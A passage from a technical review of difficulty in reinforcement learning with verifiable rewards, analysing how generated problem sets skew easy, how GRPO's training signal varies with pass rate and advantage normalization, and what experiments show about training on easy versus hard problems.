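Even a problem with a complicated reference solution can be easy. In an example from Sancaktar and colleagues, the teacher wrote a long function that decides whether a set of tasks with dependencies and deadlines can finish within a time limit. The correct output was "True" for all five test inputs, so a function that always returned "True" would have passed. The student passed on all eight attempts, once with a function that just added up the running times and compared the total with the limit.

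The teacher's own difficulty ratings are unreliable. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems that were supposed to be hard, then labeled 384 of them medium. But it also labeled most real problems from the hard category of LeetCode, a programming practice site, as easy, so its labels are poor evidence of how hard either set is.

Some teachers do add depth. *Code2Math* (2026) tested agents that run code to explore mathematics problems before revising them. In most agent-solver pairings, the solver got the revised problems right less often than the originals. Solvers also wrote longer solutions and ran out of time more often, which the paper attributes more to deeper search than to longer wording or heavier arithmetic.

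### What the filters remove

When no model can solve a problem, the problem may be hard or broken, and it is difficult to tell which automatically. Filters meant to remove broken problems therefore tend to remove hard ones too.

Liang and colleagues had a model answer each generated problem several times and discarded the problem if the most common answer made up less than half of the attempts. They tried this rule on 500 human-written problems from MATH, using a fairly weak model to supply the answers. The rule removed 56 problems. Their results imply that the most common answer was wrong for about 48 of those, so the filter was good at catching wrong answers. But the problems were sound and had known answers, and the rule removed them because they were too hard for the model to answer consistently.

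Peng and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to judge whether problems were solvable. Three experts with PhDs checked a sample and found that about 10% of the rejected problems were sound. Qwen3-32B had mistaken these for unsolvable problems because they were too hard for it. The experts also found faults in about 18% of the accepted problems, so a looser filter would probably have let in more broken problems along with the hard ones.

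Sancaktar and colleagues remove any problem that the student fails on all 32 attempts. They mention excessive difficulty, along with formatting errors, as a reason generated problems fail to qualify, so their teacher was writing some very hard problems that never reached the final set.

Discarding such problems does little harm at first if the model being trained can't solve them either, because it would learn nothing from them. It does more harm once the model has improved and the remaining problems have become easy.

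### A fixed set gets easier

Suppose a trained model starts two units below the student on the Rasch scale and gains ability while the problems stay the same. Its pass rates on Sancaktar and colleagues' four bins would change as follows:

| Share of problems | At the start | After a gain of 1 | After a gain of 2 | After a gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.43–0.81 | 0.68–0.92 | 0.85–0.97 | 0.94–0.99 |
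| 30% | 0.17–0.43 | 0.37–0.68 | 0.61–0.85 | 0.81–0.94 |
| 21% | 0.05–0.17 | 0.11–0.37 | 0.26–0.61 | 0.49–0.81 |
| 9% | 0.01–0.05 | 0.04–0.11 | 0.10–0.26 | 0.23–0.49 |

At the start, 60% of the problems have pass rates below 0.43. After a gain of two units, the model matches the student and the set is mostly easy. After a gain of three units, 70% of the problems have pass rates above 0.8. For the easiest 40%, all eight rollouts in a group would be correct at least 60% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

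Real training doesn't raise pass rates this evenly. *CircuitLens* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several fixed sets of problems, including 1,389 olympiad problems chosen by an earlier method called LIMR. The average reward on the LIMR set, which equals the average pass rate, climbed steeply and leveled off near 0.78 by step 600. Some increase was likely, because LIMR favors problems whose rewards rise in step with the model's overall progress. On another set, of problems that only weakly activated the attention heads linked to reasoning, the average reward leveled off at about 0.27.

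Part of the early change can also come from learning the format of the task. Liang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B quickly mastered many MATH problems that it had failed on all eight attempts before training. They suggest that it failed some of these because it was not yet used to reasoning tasks. If so, those problems were never very hard for it. In a separate experiment, they trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on 17,545 existing problems and afterwards classed only 1,905 (11%) as failures.

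### Sets with many hard problems

Some generated sets are hard from the start. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*, made 3,560 tasks for AI agents that use a computer terminal. They collected tens of thousands of skills, linked those that could follow one another, and had models build tasks around chains of up to seven. They then counted how many of three attempts at each task succeeded:

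| Successes in three attempts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,352 | 38% |
| 1 | 637 | 18% |
| 2 | 679 | 19% |
| 3 | 892 | 25% |

The validity check helps explain why so many hard tasks remained in the set. Fan and colleagues ran a reference solution for each task and confirmed that it passed the tests, so a task could stay even if no model solved it. Some of the unsolved tasks may be faulty, since 137 tasks had failed a second check on the quality of their instructions and tests. But even if all 137 were among the unsolved tasks, 34% of the set would still have passed both checks and gone unsolved in all three attempts.

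The same set was much easier for Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all three attempts on only 121 tasks (3%).

Collected problems can also be hard for small models. Many RLVR experiments use DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of them in 32 attempts each, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per attempt. The limit may account for some of the failures. Few of the problems were easy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B either. In *CircuitLens*, its average pass rate on the easiest tenth was 0.92 with four attempts per problem, so it solved only about 7% of the problems in the whole set on all four attempts.

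When a program writes the problems, as with knights-and-knaves puzzles, the developer can choose any mix of structural difficulty but has to run the model to measure its pass rates.

The first premise is too strong as a general claim about generated data. It fits Sancaktar and colleagues' set as measured by their student, and the problems that Liang and colleagues' model wrote for itself, but not the distribution that Fan and colleagues published for their terminal tasks. A skew towards easy problems is most likely when the teacher is no stronger than the model that will train on its problems, or when problems can enter the set only after a model has solved them. A set that starts out hard can also become mostly easy during training, so a developer who checks the distribution only before training could miss this change.

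## How much training signal a problem gives at each difficulty

A problem that the model solves every time gives no training signal, but most "easy" problems still give some because the model occasionally fails them. Premise 2, that easy problems supply much of the signal, could therefore still be true. That depends on how quickly the signal shrinks as the pass rate approaches 1, which can be worked out with a little algebra.

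### How often a group is all right or all wrong

Suppose a problem has pass rate $p$ and the model makes $G$ independent attempts at it. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a zero-variance group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
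| 0.7 or 0.3 | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.97 or 0.03 | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 72% |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) calculates that, for groups of eight, more than half have zero reward variance when the pass rate is below 0.083. The formula is symmetrical, so the same is true above 0.917. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time therefore still gives a group with both correct and incorrect answers more than half the time.

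The formula applies to one problem at a time. Aphale and Liu also apply it to the average pass rate of a whole problem set, which underestimates the share of zero-variance groups whenever pass rates vary. If half the problems have a pass rate of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.8%, but the true share is 66%.

Real problem sets can be closer to the second figure. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B based on 64 rollouts per problem. With groups of eight rollouts, 44% of groups would have zero variance. Even with groups of 64, 17% would. The model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never.

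### How large the update is

Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they change the model. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct. Without division by the standard deviation, each correct rollout has an advantage of $(G-k)/G$ and each wrong one has $-k/G$. For every rollout there is a direction in which to move the model's parameters that makes this rollout more likely, and the advantage multiplies that direction. Averaging over the group and collecting terms gives

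$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,\left(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\right),$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction for the correct rollouts and $\bar s_-$ the average for the wrong ones. The bracket points towards the correct solutions and away from the wrong ones. The fraction in front sets the size of the update, and it equals the variance of the group's marks. For eight rollouts it is 0.25 when four are correct, 0.19 when six are, and 0.11 when seven are.

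To find the average over many groups, note that $k(G-k)$ counts the pairs of rollouts in which one is right and the other wrong. A group contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, and any given pair disagrees with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the average number of disagreeing pairs is $G(G-1)p(1-p)$. Dividing by $G^2$ gives the expected variance:

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}.$$

A problem's training signal is strongest at a pass rate of 0.5, where two attempts are most likely to have different outcomes. It is weaker at 0.9, where there are few failures to compare with the successes, and equally weak at 0.1, where successes are rare.

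The average already counts zero-variance groups as zeros, so there is no need to subtract them again. Group size multiplies the result by the same factor for every problem, 7/8 for groups of eight, so it changes the overall strength of the updates but not how they divide between easy and hard problems.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The standard deviation of a group's marks is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Before the original GRPO's division, the size of the update is set by the square of the standard deviation, and after it by the standard deviation itself. Bay and Yearick give this identity in their July 2026 paper. For very large groups, the division makes the signal from a problem proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $p(1-p)$.

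Taking the square root of a number between 0 and 1 raises small values more than large ones, so the curve is flatter. The table compares each pass rate with 0.5, on the assumption that the bracket, $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$, has the same length for every problem.

| Pass rate | No division | Division, groups of 8 | Division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 84% | 89% | 92% |
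| 0.8 or 0.2 | 64% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| 0.97 or 0.03 | 12% | 16% | 34% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 4% | 6% | 20% |

Small groups undo much of the effect, because a problem with a pass rate near 0 or 1 rarely produces a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 reaches 95% of its large-group signal with 11 rollouts, while one with a pass rate of 0.05 or 0.95 needs 69.

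The division also changes the training objective. Without it, as in Dr. GRPO, the updates raise the average pass rate. With it, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that they raise the average of an increasing function of the pass rate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a short proof that for very large groups this function is $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem, but they weight gains in pass rate differently. The slope of the arcsine function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is smallest at 0.5 and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Under this objective, raising a pass rate from 0.90 to 0.99, or from 0.01 to 0.10, counts about two and a half times as much as raising one from 0.45 to 0.54.

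Because of that slope, GRPO's signal peaks at a pass rate of 0.5 even though, as Liu, Chen and colleagues objected, GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. The extra weight applies to each unit of improvement in the pass rate, but near the ends a given change in the model's parameters moves the pass rate very little. Multiplying the two effects gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) measure progress on a problem by the angle $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of by $p$. By that measure, GRPO gives every problem the same weight except close to the two ends, where zero-variance groups become common.

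With very large groups, Big-Math problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would supply 13.9% of the signal without division and 24.7% with it. Bay and Yearick also simulated training with groups of eight, where division raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

The division favors the hardest problems as much as it does the easiest. In the same simulation, the average pass rate on the initially hardest quarter of problems rose to 0.99 after 150 training steps with division and to 0.88 without it. Each simulated problem had its own parameter, so learning one could not affect another. The simulation therefore tests the arithmetic of the signal but not premises 3 and 4.

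A single rollout can have a very large effect on the update. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the advantages after division by the group's standard deviation as $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$ for a wrong one, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that is correct. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, each of the seven gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. In an evenly split group, a failure gets −1. Without the division, the failures in these two groups would get −0.875 and −0.5. On an easy problem, most of what the model learns from a group may therefore depend on one unusual rollout, so it matters a great deal whether the verifier marked that rollout correctly.

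### Are the advantages biased by difficulty?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that GRPO-style methods learn too little from hard problems and exploit easy ones too much. They start from the fact that the group's average, $\hat p$, is only an estimate of the true pass rate, $p$. A rollout's advantage under the true rate would be its mark minus $p$, but GRPO subtracts $\hat p$ instead.

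Over all groups, $\hat p$ is correct on average, but zero-variance groups give no update, and the remaining groups are a biased sample. Take a problem with a pass rate of 0.9 and groups of eight. Excluding the groups where every rollout is correct lowers the average of $\hat p$ from 0.9 to about 0.82, so the problem looks harder than it is. A correct rollout then gets an average advantage of +0.17, although its mark minus the true pass rate is +0.10. A wrong one gets −0.79 instead of −0.90. With a pass rate of 0.1, the errors are reversed, so a correct rollout gets +0.79 instead of +0.90, and a wrong one gets −0.17 instead of −0.10.

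On very easy problems, those with a true pass rate above 0.875, every mixed group of eight rollouts makes the advantages too high, because a mixed group can contain at most seven correct rollouts and so $\hat p$ cannot exceed 0.875. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias, since the standard deviation comes from the same unrepresentative groups.

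These results are correct, but they don't mean that easy problems get more signal than the formulas above imply, because $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$ already averages over all groups. On an easy problem, correct rollouts get too much credit in mixed groups and none in all-correct groups, and the two errors offset each other. Without division, the average update from a problem of any difficulty is exactly 7/8 of the update that the true pass rate would give. Adding the bias to the signal shares would therefore count the same effect twice. Yang and colleagues state that their result concerns only the mixed groups.

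The remedy tracks the model's progress and gives more weight to hard problems and less to easy ones. It improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the bias had been causing harm, because the extra weight on hard problems may have helped even if the bias was harmless.

### How the signal divides in an easy-heavy set

Sancaktar and colleagues' problem set shows what these formulas imply in practice. Multiplying the number of problems in each bin by the signal at the middle of the bin gives these shares:

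| Pass rate | Share of problems | Signal, no division | Signal, division, groups of 8 | Signal, division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85–0.97 | 40% | 21% | 24% | 30% |
| 0.61–0.85 | 30% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| 0.26–0.61 | 21% | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| 0.10–0.26 | 9% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

The no-division column fits their training runs, which left out the division. The calculation assumes that training draws every problem equally often, that the updates differ only in size, and that the trained model has the same pass rates as the student.

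The easiest bin supplies 21% of the signal, which is about half what its number of problems would suggest but still two and a half times what the hardest bin supplies. The two easier bins together supply 59% without division and 64% with division in very large groups. The objection about solved problems is therefore strong only very close to 1. At 0.91, the middle of the easiest bin, one problem gives about a third as much signal as a problem at 0.5, and the bin has 10,000 problems. Without division, it takes about three problems at 0.9 to match one at 0.5, about nine at 0.97, and 25 at 0.99.

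The easiest bin's share of the signal therefore depends on the pass rates within it. Without division, its 10,000 problems would supply 9% of the signal if they all had a pass rate of 0.97, and 29% if they all had a pass rate of 0.85.

Discarding zero-variance groups after generating them would not change the shares. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that this only rescales the objective, since those groups contributed nothing. Scaling the advantages differently would change the shares a good deal. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Zyphra model trained with a different scaling. Most of its reinforcement learning divided advantages by the group's average mark instead of its standard deviation. In large groups, that makes the signal proportional to $1-p$, which keeps rising as problems get harder, as long as the model sometimes solves them. With this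 scaling, the easiest bin in Sancaktar and colleagues' set would supply 12% of the signal and the hardest 24%.

The assumption about pass rates is the least realistic one. If the trained model again starts two units below the student on the Rasch scale and then gains ability, the shares of the signal without division change like this:

| Student's pass rate | At the start | After a gain of 1 | After a gain of 2 | After a gain of 3 |
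|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85–0.97 | 55% | 36% | 21% | 12% |
| 0.61–0.85 | 33% | 41% | 38% | 28% |
| 0.26–0.61 | 10% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| 0.10–0.26 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 19% |

At the start, the two easier bins supply 88% of the signal, so in that sense premise 2 is, if anything, an understatement. But the trained model's pass rate on the easiest bin would be about 0.58, close to the ideal, so these problems are easy only for the student. As the model improves, more of the signal comes from harder problems, even though the training set stays the same.

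The calculation gives less support to the other half of premise 2, that very easy problems continue to dominate later in training. The easiest bin would keep supplying most of the signal only if the model's pass rate on it stayed middling. If the model learned only the easiest problems, their signal would fade even faster. If easy problems do harm later learning, the more likely cause is the effect of early updates on the model, because few updates come from those problems in the later stages.

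### Why a strong signal may do little good

All of these shares depend only on the sizes of the updates, but their directions matter too. A hundred identical updates add up to one a hundred times as long, while a hundred equally long updates in unrelated directions add up to one only about ten times as long. If gradients from easy problems generally resemble one another, as Chen, He and Zhao found, easy problems influence the combined update more than the tables suggest.

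Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, measured gradient lengths directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, sorted the problems by how often the trained model solved them, and discarded those it never solved. Gradients were longer on the easier subsets, and they concluded that easy problems dominate the gradient and bias training towards progress on those problems at the expense of hard ones. This fits premise 2, but the result is hard to compare with the formulas because the problems were sorted by pass rate after training. A problem that the model solves nine times in ten after training may have had a pass rate of 0.5 before it, where the formulas predict the strongest signal. A long gradient on one subset also does not establish how much that subset would contribute to a mixed batch.

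A problem can give a strong signal even when the model has little left to learn from it. Problems with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 give equally strong signals, but the pass rate can rise by 0.9 on the first and by only 0.1 on the second.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theoretical argument for problems of medium difficulty that runs into this distinction. They consider training that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a number $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. They then measure how far the starting model is from the best one on each problem. The distance is

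$$\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)-\frac{p}{\beta},$$

and they state that it is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which peaks at 0.5. The lower bound is only an approximation for strong penalties. With $\beta=1$ and $p=0.9$, the distance is 0.035 and the supposed minimum is 0.045. With a weaker penalty the peak moves towards hard problems. For $\beta=0.1$ the distance is 6.7 at a pass rate of 0.1, 4.3 at 0.5, and 0.9 at 0.9. Sancaktar and colleagues used no such penalty at all. The argument therefore supports medium problems as the source of the strongest signal per step, but by its own measure the model has further to go on hard ones.

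In Aphale and Liu's experiments, more signal at the start went with a worse result. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B to imitate worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. The extra imitation raised its average pass rate on test problems from 0.15 to 0.19, which by the formula should mean slightly more signal. But its best pass@10 during GRPO training was 0.48, down from 0.81 with less imitation. Aphale and Liu attribute the drop to lower entropy. The heavily trained version started with about half the entropy of the other and lost more of it during GRPO. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no such drop, so the effect depends on more than the amount of imitation.

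When the model solves a problem almost every time, the training signal may also come mostly from verifier mistakes. If the verifier randomly rejects 2% of correct solutions, then on a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5, only 2% of the rejected rollouts are correct. That share rises to 15% at a pass rate of 0.9, 39% at 0.97, and 66% at 0.99. On a problem the model always solves, every rejection is an error, yet 15% of groups of eight would contain both accepted and rejected rollouts and would therefore change the model. False acceptances cause the same problem on hard problems. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong solutions, two thirds of the accepted rollouts are wrong on a problem with a true pass rate of 0.01.

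Systematic errors are worse than random ones, which mostly add noise because they push the model in no consistent direction. If a problem's tests reject one valid method, training on that problem keeps steering the model away from the method, and there are few real failures to outweigh this.

Washbourne and colleagues report similar trouble from training ZAYA1-8B. They write that even a rough verifier is useful early in training, but that near saturation, small verifier errors, incomplete tests and lopsided answer distributions can dominate the remaining gradient. When learning stalled, they could usually trace it to problems that were too easy, problems that the model could not solve within its rollout budget, or flaws in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. This is a judgement from experience, and they did not run a controlled comparison of the three causes.

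Nguyen and colleagues compared training on problems of different difficulty. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a pass@128 of 68.8% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, before reinforcement learning. It had 66.4% after training only on easy problems and 69.9% after the same number of steps only on hard ones. They ran each setting once, so differences of one or two points could be chance. Still, the model trained on easy problems could solve slightly fewer problems than before, even though the easy problems gave larger gradients.

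## What counts as overfitting to easy problems, and what single-level training shows

Researchers use the phrase "overfitting to easy problems" for at least four different results, and each needs its own measurement. They often don't mean overfitting in the usual sense, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

### Four meanings

| Meaning | What happens | How to detect it |
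|---|---|---|
| Memorization | The model learns particular training problems rather than a general skill | Its pass rate rises more on the training problems than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty |
| Difficulty trade-off | The model gets better at easy problems and worse at harder ones | On new problems sorted by difficulty, its pass rate rises on the easy ones and falls on the others |
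| Saturation | The model solves the training problems so reliably that it has little left to learn from them | The share of groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts drops towards zero |
| Narrowing | The model's attempts become more alike, and it loses approaches that occasionally worked | Pass@k at large k falls below the starting model's |

A single average score can hide the difference. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one of them 50% of the time and the other 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass rate has risen from 27.5% to 47.5%, so training looks like a success. But its pass@128 has fallen from almost 100% to about 50%, because it can no longer solve the harder problem. This is both narrowing and a difficulty trade-off, although the model may not have memorized anything.

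Memorization seems to matter least in RLVR. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then gave both copies the test. If the model were memorizing, the second copy should score much higher. After five passes through the data with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.04% on MATH when trained on the training problems and 74.00% when trained on the test problems. On GSM8K, the scores were 91.72% and 91.87%. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, the gap on MATH was 22 points.

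Chen, Zhang and colleagues blame the benchmarks, whose training and test problems they consider too similar to reveal much about generalization. The result is still evidence against memorization, since training on the exact test problems gave the model almost no advantage. But it pools problems of all difficulties, and a model trained on the same small set of easy problems many more than five times might behave differently.

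### Harm or wasted computing time

Training two copies of a model with the same budget, one on easy problems and one on harder ones, shows which training worked better. Comparing both with the starting model also shows whether the easy problems did harm or only wasted computing time. If the copy trained on easy problems scores higher on hard problems than the starting model but lower than the other copy, the easy problems helped less than the harder ones did. If it scores lower than the starting model, training made it worse at hard problems.

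Neither comparison fully tests premise 4, which is about how well the model can learn hard problems later. A full test requires a second stage, in which the experimenter trains both the easy-trained model and a fresh copy on hard problems.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule (level 1) to reasoning from first principles (level 5). They then trained a separate copy of each model on each level. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each copy solved. These results are easy to misread without comparing them to the starting model's score.

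| Training problems | 3B model, level 1 test | 3B model, level 5 test | 7B model, level 1 test | 7B model, level 5 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 92.5 | 22.5 | 97.5 | 50.0 |
| Level 1 | 97.5 | 32.5 | 97.5 | 50.0 |
| Level 2 | 95.0 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 47.5 |
| Level 3 | 97.5 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 50.0 |
| Level 4 | 95.0 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 55.0 |
| Level 5 | 95.0 | 47.5 | 97.5 | 52.5 |

They conclude that the 3B model trained on level 1 relies on shallow tricks that fail on harder problems, because it scores 97.5% on level 1 and only 32.5% on level 5. But training on level 1, the easiest problems, raised the model's level 5 score by 10 points, twice its gain on level 1. Training on level 5 raised the level 5 score by 25 points. The easy problems therefore helped less on level 5 than the hard ones did, but they did no visible harm.

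Even that conclusion is weakly supported. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 test problems per level, so the 15-point advantage of level 5 training over level 1 training amounts to six problems. For the 7B model, the best and worst training levels differ by only three problems on the level 5 test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep using this same test, which tends to inflate scores.

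A second set of results used a larger test, apparently 200 problems per level, drawn from the problems the various copies had trained on. On this test, training on level 1 lowered the 3B model's level 5 score from 43.5% to 41.0%, a loss of five problems, and left the 7B model's score unchanged at 52.0%. Together, these results don't establish a difficulty trade-off.

### The Meta FAIR experiments

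Sancaktar and colleagues reported a trade-off when they trained Qwen3-8B Base only on generated function-writing problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems with its own easy, medium and hard labels, the model's overall score matched that of a model trained on real contest problems. But most of the gain came from easy problems, while performance on medium problems fell.

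In a related run, the same model trained on 25,000 real and 20,000 generated problems did better than a copy trained on 81,000 real problems at every level of LiveCodeBench except medium, the same weak spot as before.

These runs raise the suspicion that the difficulty mix is at fault, but they cannot confirm it, because generated problems differ from real ones in other ways too. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore trained copies of Qwen3-8B Base on generated problems from one difficulty level at a time. Each copy had 3,036 problems, and they repeated each run with three random seeds:

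| Training set | Student's pass rate | Successes in 32 attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.81–0.91 | 26–29 | Early gains and the fastest convergence |
| Medium | 0.41–0.59 | 13–19 | Slightly slower, but equal or better overall, and better than the easy set on medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems |
| Hard | 0.05–0.16 | 2–5 | Much slower; behind on LiveCodeBench but competitive on mathematics tests |

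This is the most direct evidence for the warning, since the number of problems stays the same and only their difficulty changes. It supports a weak version of the difficulty trade-off, in which training on easy problems leads to worse performance on harder problems than training on medium ones does. It is not evidence that training on easy problems makes a model worse than it was before training.

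The size of the effect is also uncertain. Sancaktar and colleagues report training curves but no table of final scores, and they describe the medium set's overall performance only as comparable or better. Three seeds are too few to measure a small difference precisely, though they can reveal a large one.

The difficulty labels are another complication, because GPT-OSS 120B set them but the model being trained was much smaller. If Qwen3-8B Base started two units below the student on the Rasch scale, its pass rates would have been about 0.37–0.58 on the easy set, 0.09–0.16 on the medium set and 0.01–0.03 on the hard set. The "easy" problems would then have started close to the ideal difficulty, and the "medium" ones would have been hard. That would explain why the easy set gave fast early progress and the hard set gave so little.

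It would also change the practical lesson. A developer who concluded from the result that they should train on problems with a pass rate near 0.5 might choose the set that did worse on harder tests. It might be better to start with problems that the model solves only about one time in eight, which become medium problems as it improves. Measuring the three sets again with Qwen3-8B Base would show which reading is right.

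### Too easy, or too much alike?

A later experiment in the same paper suggests another cause. Sancaktar and colleagues compared two sets of 20,000 generated problems. One contained only function-writing problems. The other had 5,000 problems of each of four types:

- writing a function that fits given inputs and outputs
- finding an input that makes a given function produce a given output
- working out what a function returns for a given input
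- finding an input that makes a test fail

The model again overfitted to easy LiveCodeBench problems at the expense of medium ones when trained on the function-writing set, but not when trained on the four types. The varied set also gave better results on mathematics tests. On LiveCodeBench it gave a slightly lower pass@1 but a higher pass@10, as one would expect if variety in the training problems reduces narrowing.

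So the original problem may have been too little variety rather than too many easy problems. A model trained on only one type of task can specialize in whatever earns reward on that type, which might help with simple contest problems but not harder ones.

The experiment does not rule out difficulty as the cause, because the two sets may have had different difficulty distributions. Sancaktar and colleagues matched the distributions of student pass rates when they compared two sources of seeds, but they do not describe doing so for the four task types. If problems of the three added types were harder on average, the varied set would also have been harder.

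However, the single-level runs varied difficulty within one task type, function writing, and difficulty still made a difference. Difficulty and task variety could both contribute, and a developer could separate their effects by training on four datasets, with either one task type or four and either an easy-heavy or a balanced difficulty mix.

### Easy-only and mixed training on other generated problems

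*Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) compared easy sets with mixed ones, using program-generated problems. The counting problems involve filtering and combining a range of integers, the graph problems involve finding things like the longest path through a network, and the spatial problems involve working out where objects end up after a series of moves. Ten language models attempted each problem once. A problem counted as easy if at least 67% of the models solved it, and the mixed sets had about equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems.

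They trained Qwen3-4B on 100, 200 or 500 problems, with a fixed number of training steps for each type of task. The table gives accuracy on new problems of mixed difficulty, in percent:

| Task | Training set | Starting model | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting | Mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graph | Easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
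| Graph | Mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial | Easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial | Mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Bauer and colleagues emphasize that training on 100 mixed counting problems worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, so mixed training can be up to five times as efficient. Across the whole table, though, easy training beat mixed training in five of the nine comparisons and lost the other four. Easy training also beat the starting model in eight of nine cases.

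The exception is the model trained on 100 easy counting problems, which ended more than nine points below the starting model. Unstable training is a more likely cause than overfitting to easy problems in general. A model that was overfitting in that way should have stayed good at easy problems, but this model's average reward on new ones fell from 0.89 halfway through training to 0.59 by the end. The size of its updates also spiked to more than 850 times the normal level. Each setting had only one run, so it is impossible to tell whether 100 easy problems usually cause such a collapse or whether this run was unlucky.

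The counting results show some sign of a difficulty trade-off, with models trained on easy problems specializing in easy questions and models trained on mixed difficulties scoring more evenly. The spatial results had no such pattern. On graph problems, neither kind of training carried over well to medium and hard questions. The larger graphs needed long answers, and many rollouts hit the 2,048-token limit before giving one, so many problems in the mixed sets were hard partly because of the limit.

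### Easy and hard charts

*Chart-RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that reads images, to answer questions about charts. The easy set had 6,200 charts, with questions that required reading off one value, such as the sodium content of a numbered sample. The hard set had only 448 charts, with questions that took several steps, such as finding the accuracy of the model with the second-longest running time.

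| Training set | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| 6,200 easy charts | 34.8 | 36.0 |
| 448 hard charts | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| 10 hard charts | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Training on 6,200 easy charts lowered the scores by about 1% in relative terms, while training on 448 hard charts raised them by 16.8% and 11.5%. The loss is too small to count as evidence of harm, since on MultiChartQA it amounts to eight of 2,000 questions, well within sampling error. The lack of improvement from that many easy charts is more striking.

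Zhang and colleagues attribute it to overfitting on limited patterns, and their training curves suggest saturation. Average reward on the easy set quickly reached about 0.9 and then barely rose, while on the hard set it started at 0.2 and kept climbing. But an average of 0.9 does not prove that the signal ran out. Many groups would still be mixed if the model solved each problem about 90% of the time, whereas none would be if it always solved 90% of the problems and never the rest.

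The sets also differ in more than difficulty. The easy charts came from PlotQA and the hard ones from CharXiv, so the charts and the style of question changed along with the number of steps. Training on ten hard charts produced about two thirds of the gain from training on 448. Ten examples cannot teach a model much about the range of charts it will be given, so part of the benefit probably came from something more general, such as a habit of working through a question in steps, which easy questions that need only one step would not reinforce.

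### Running out of signal

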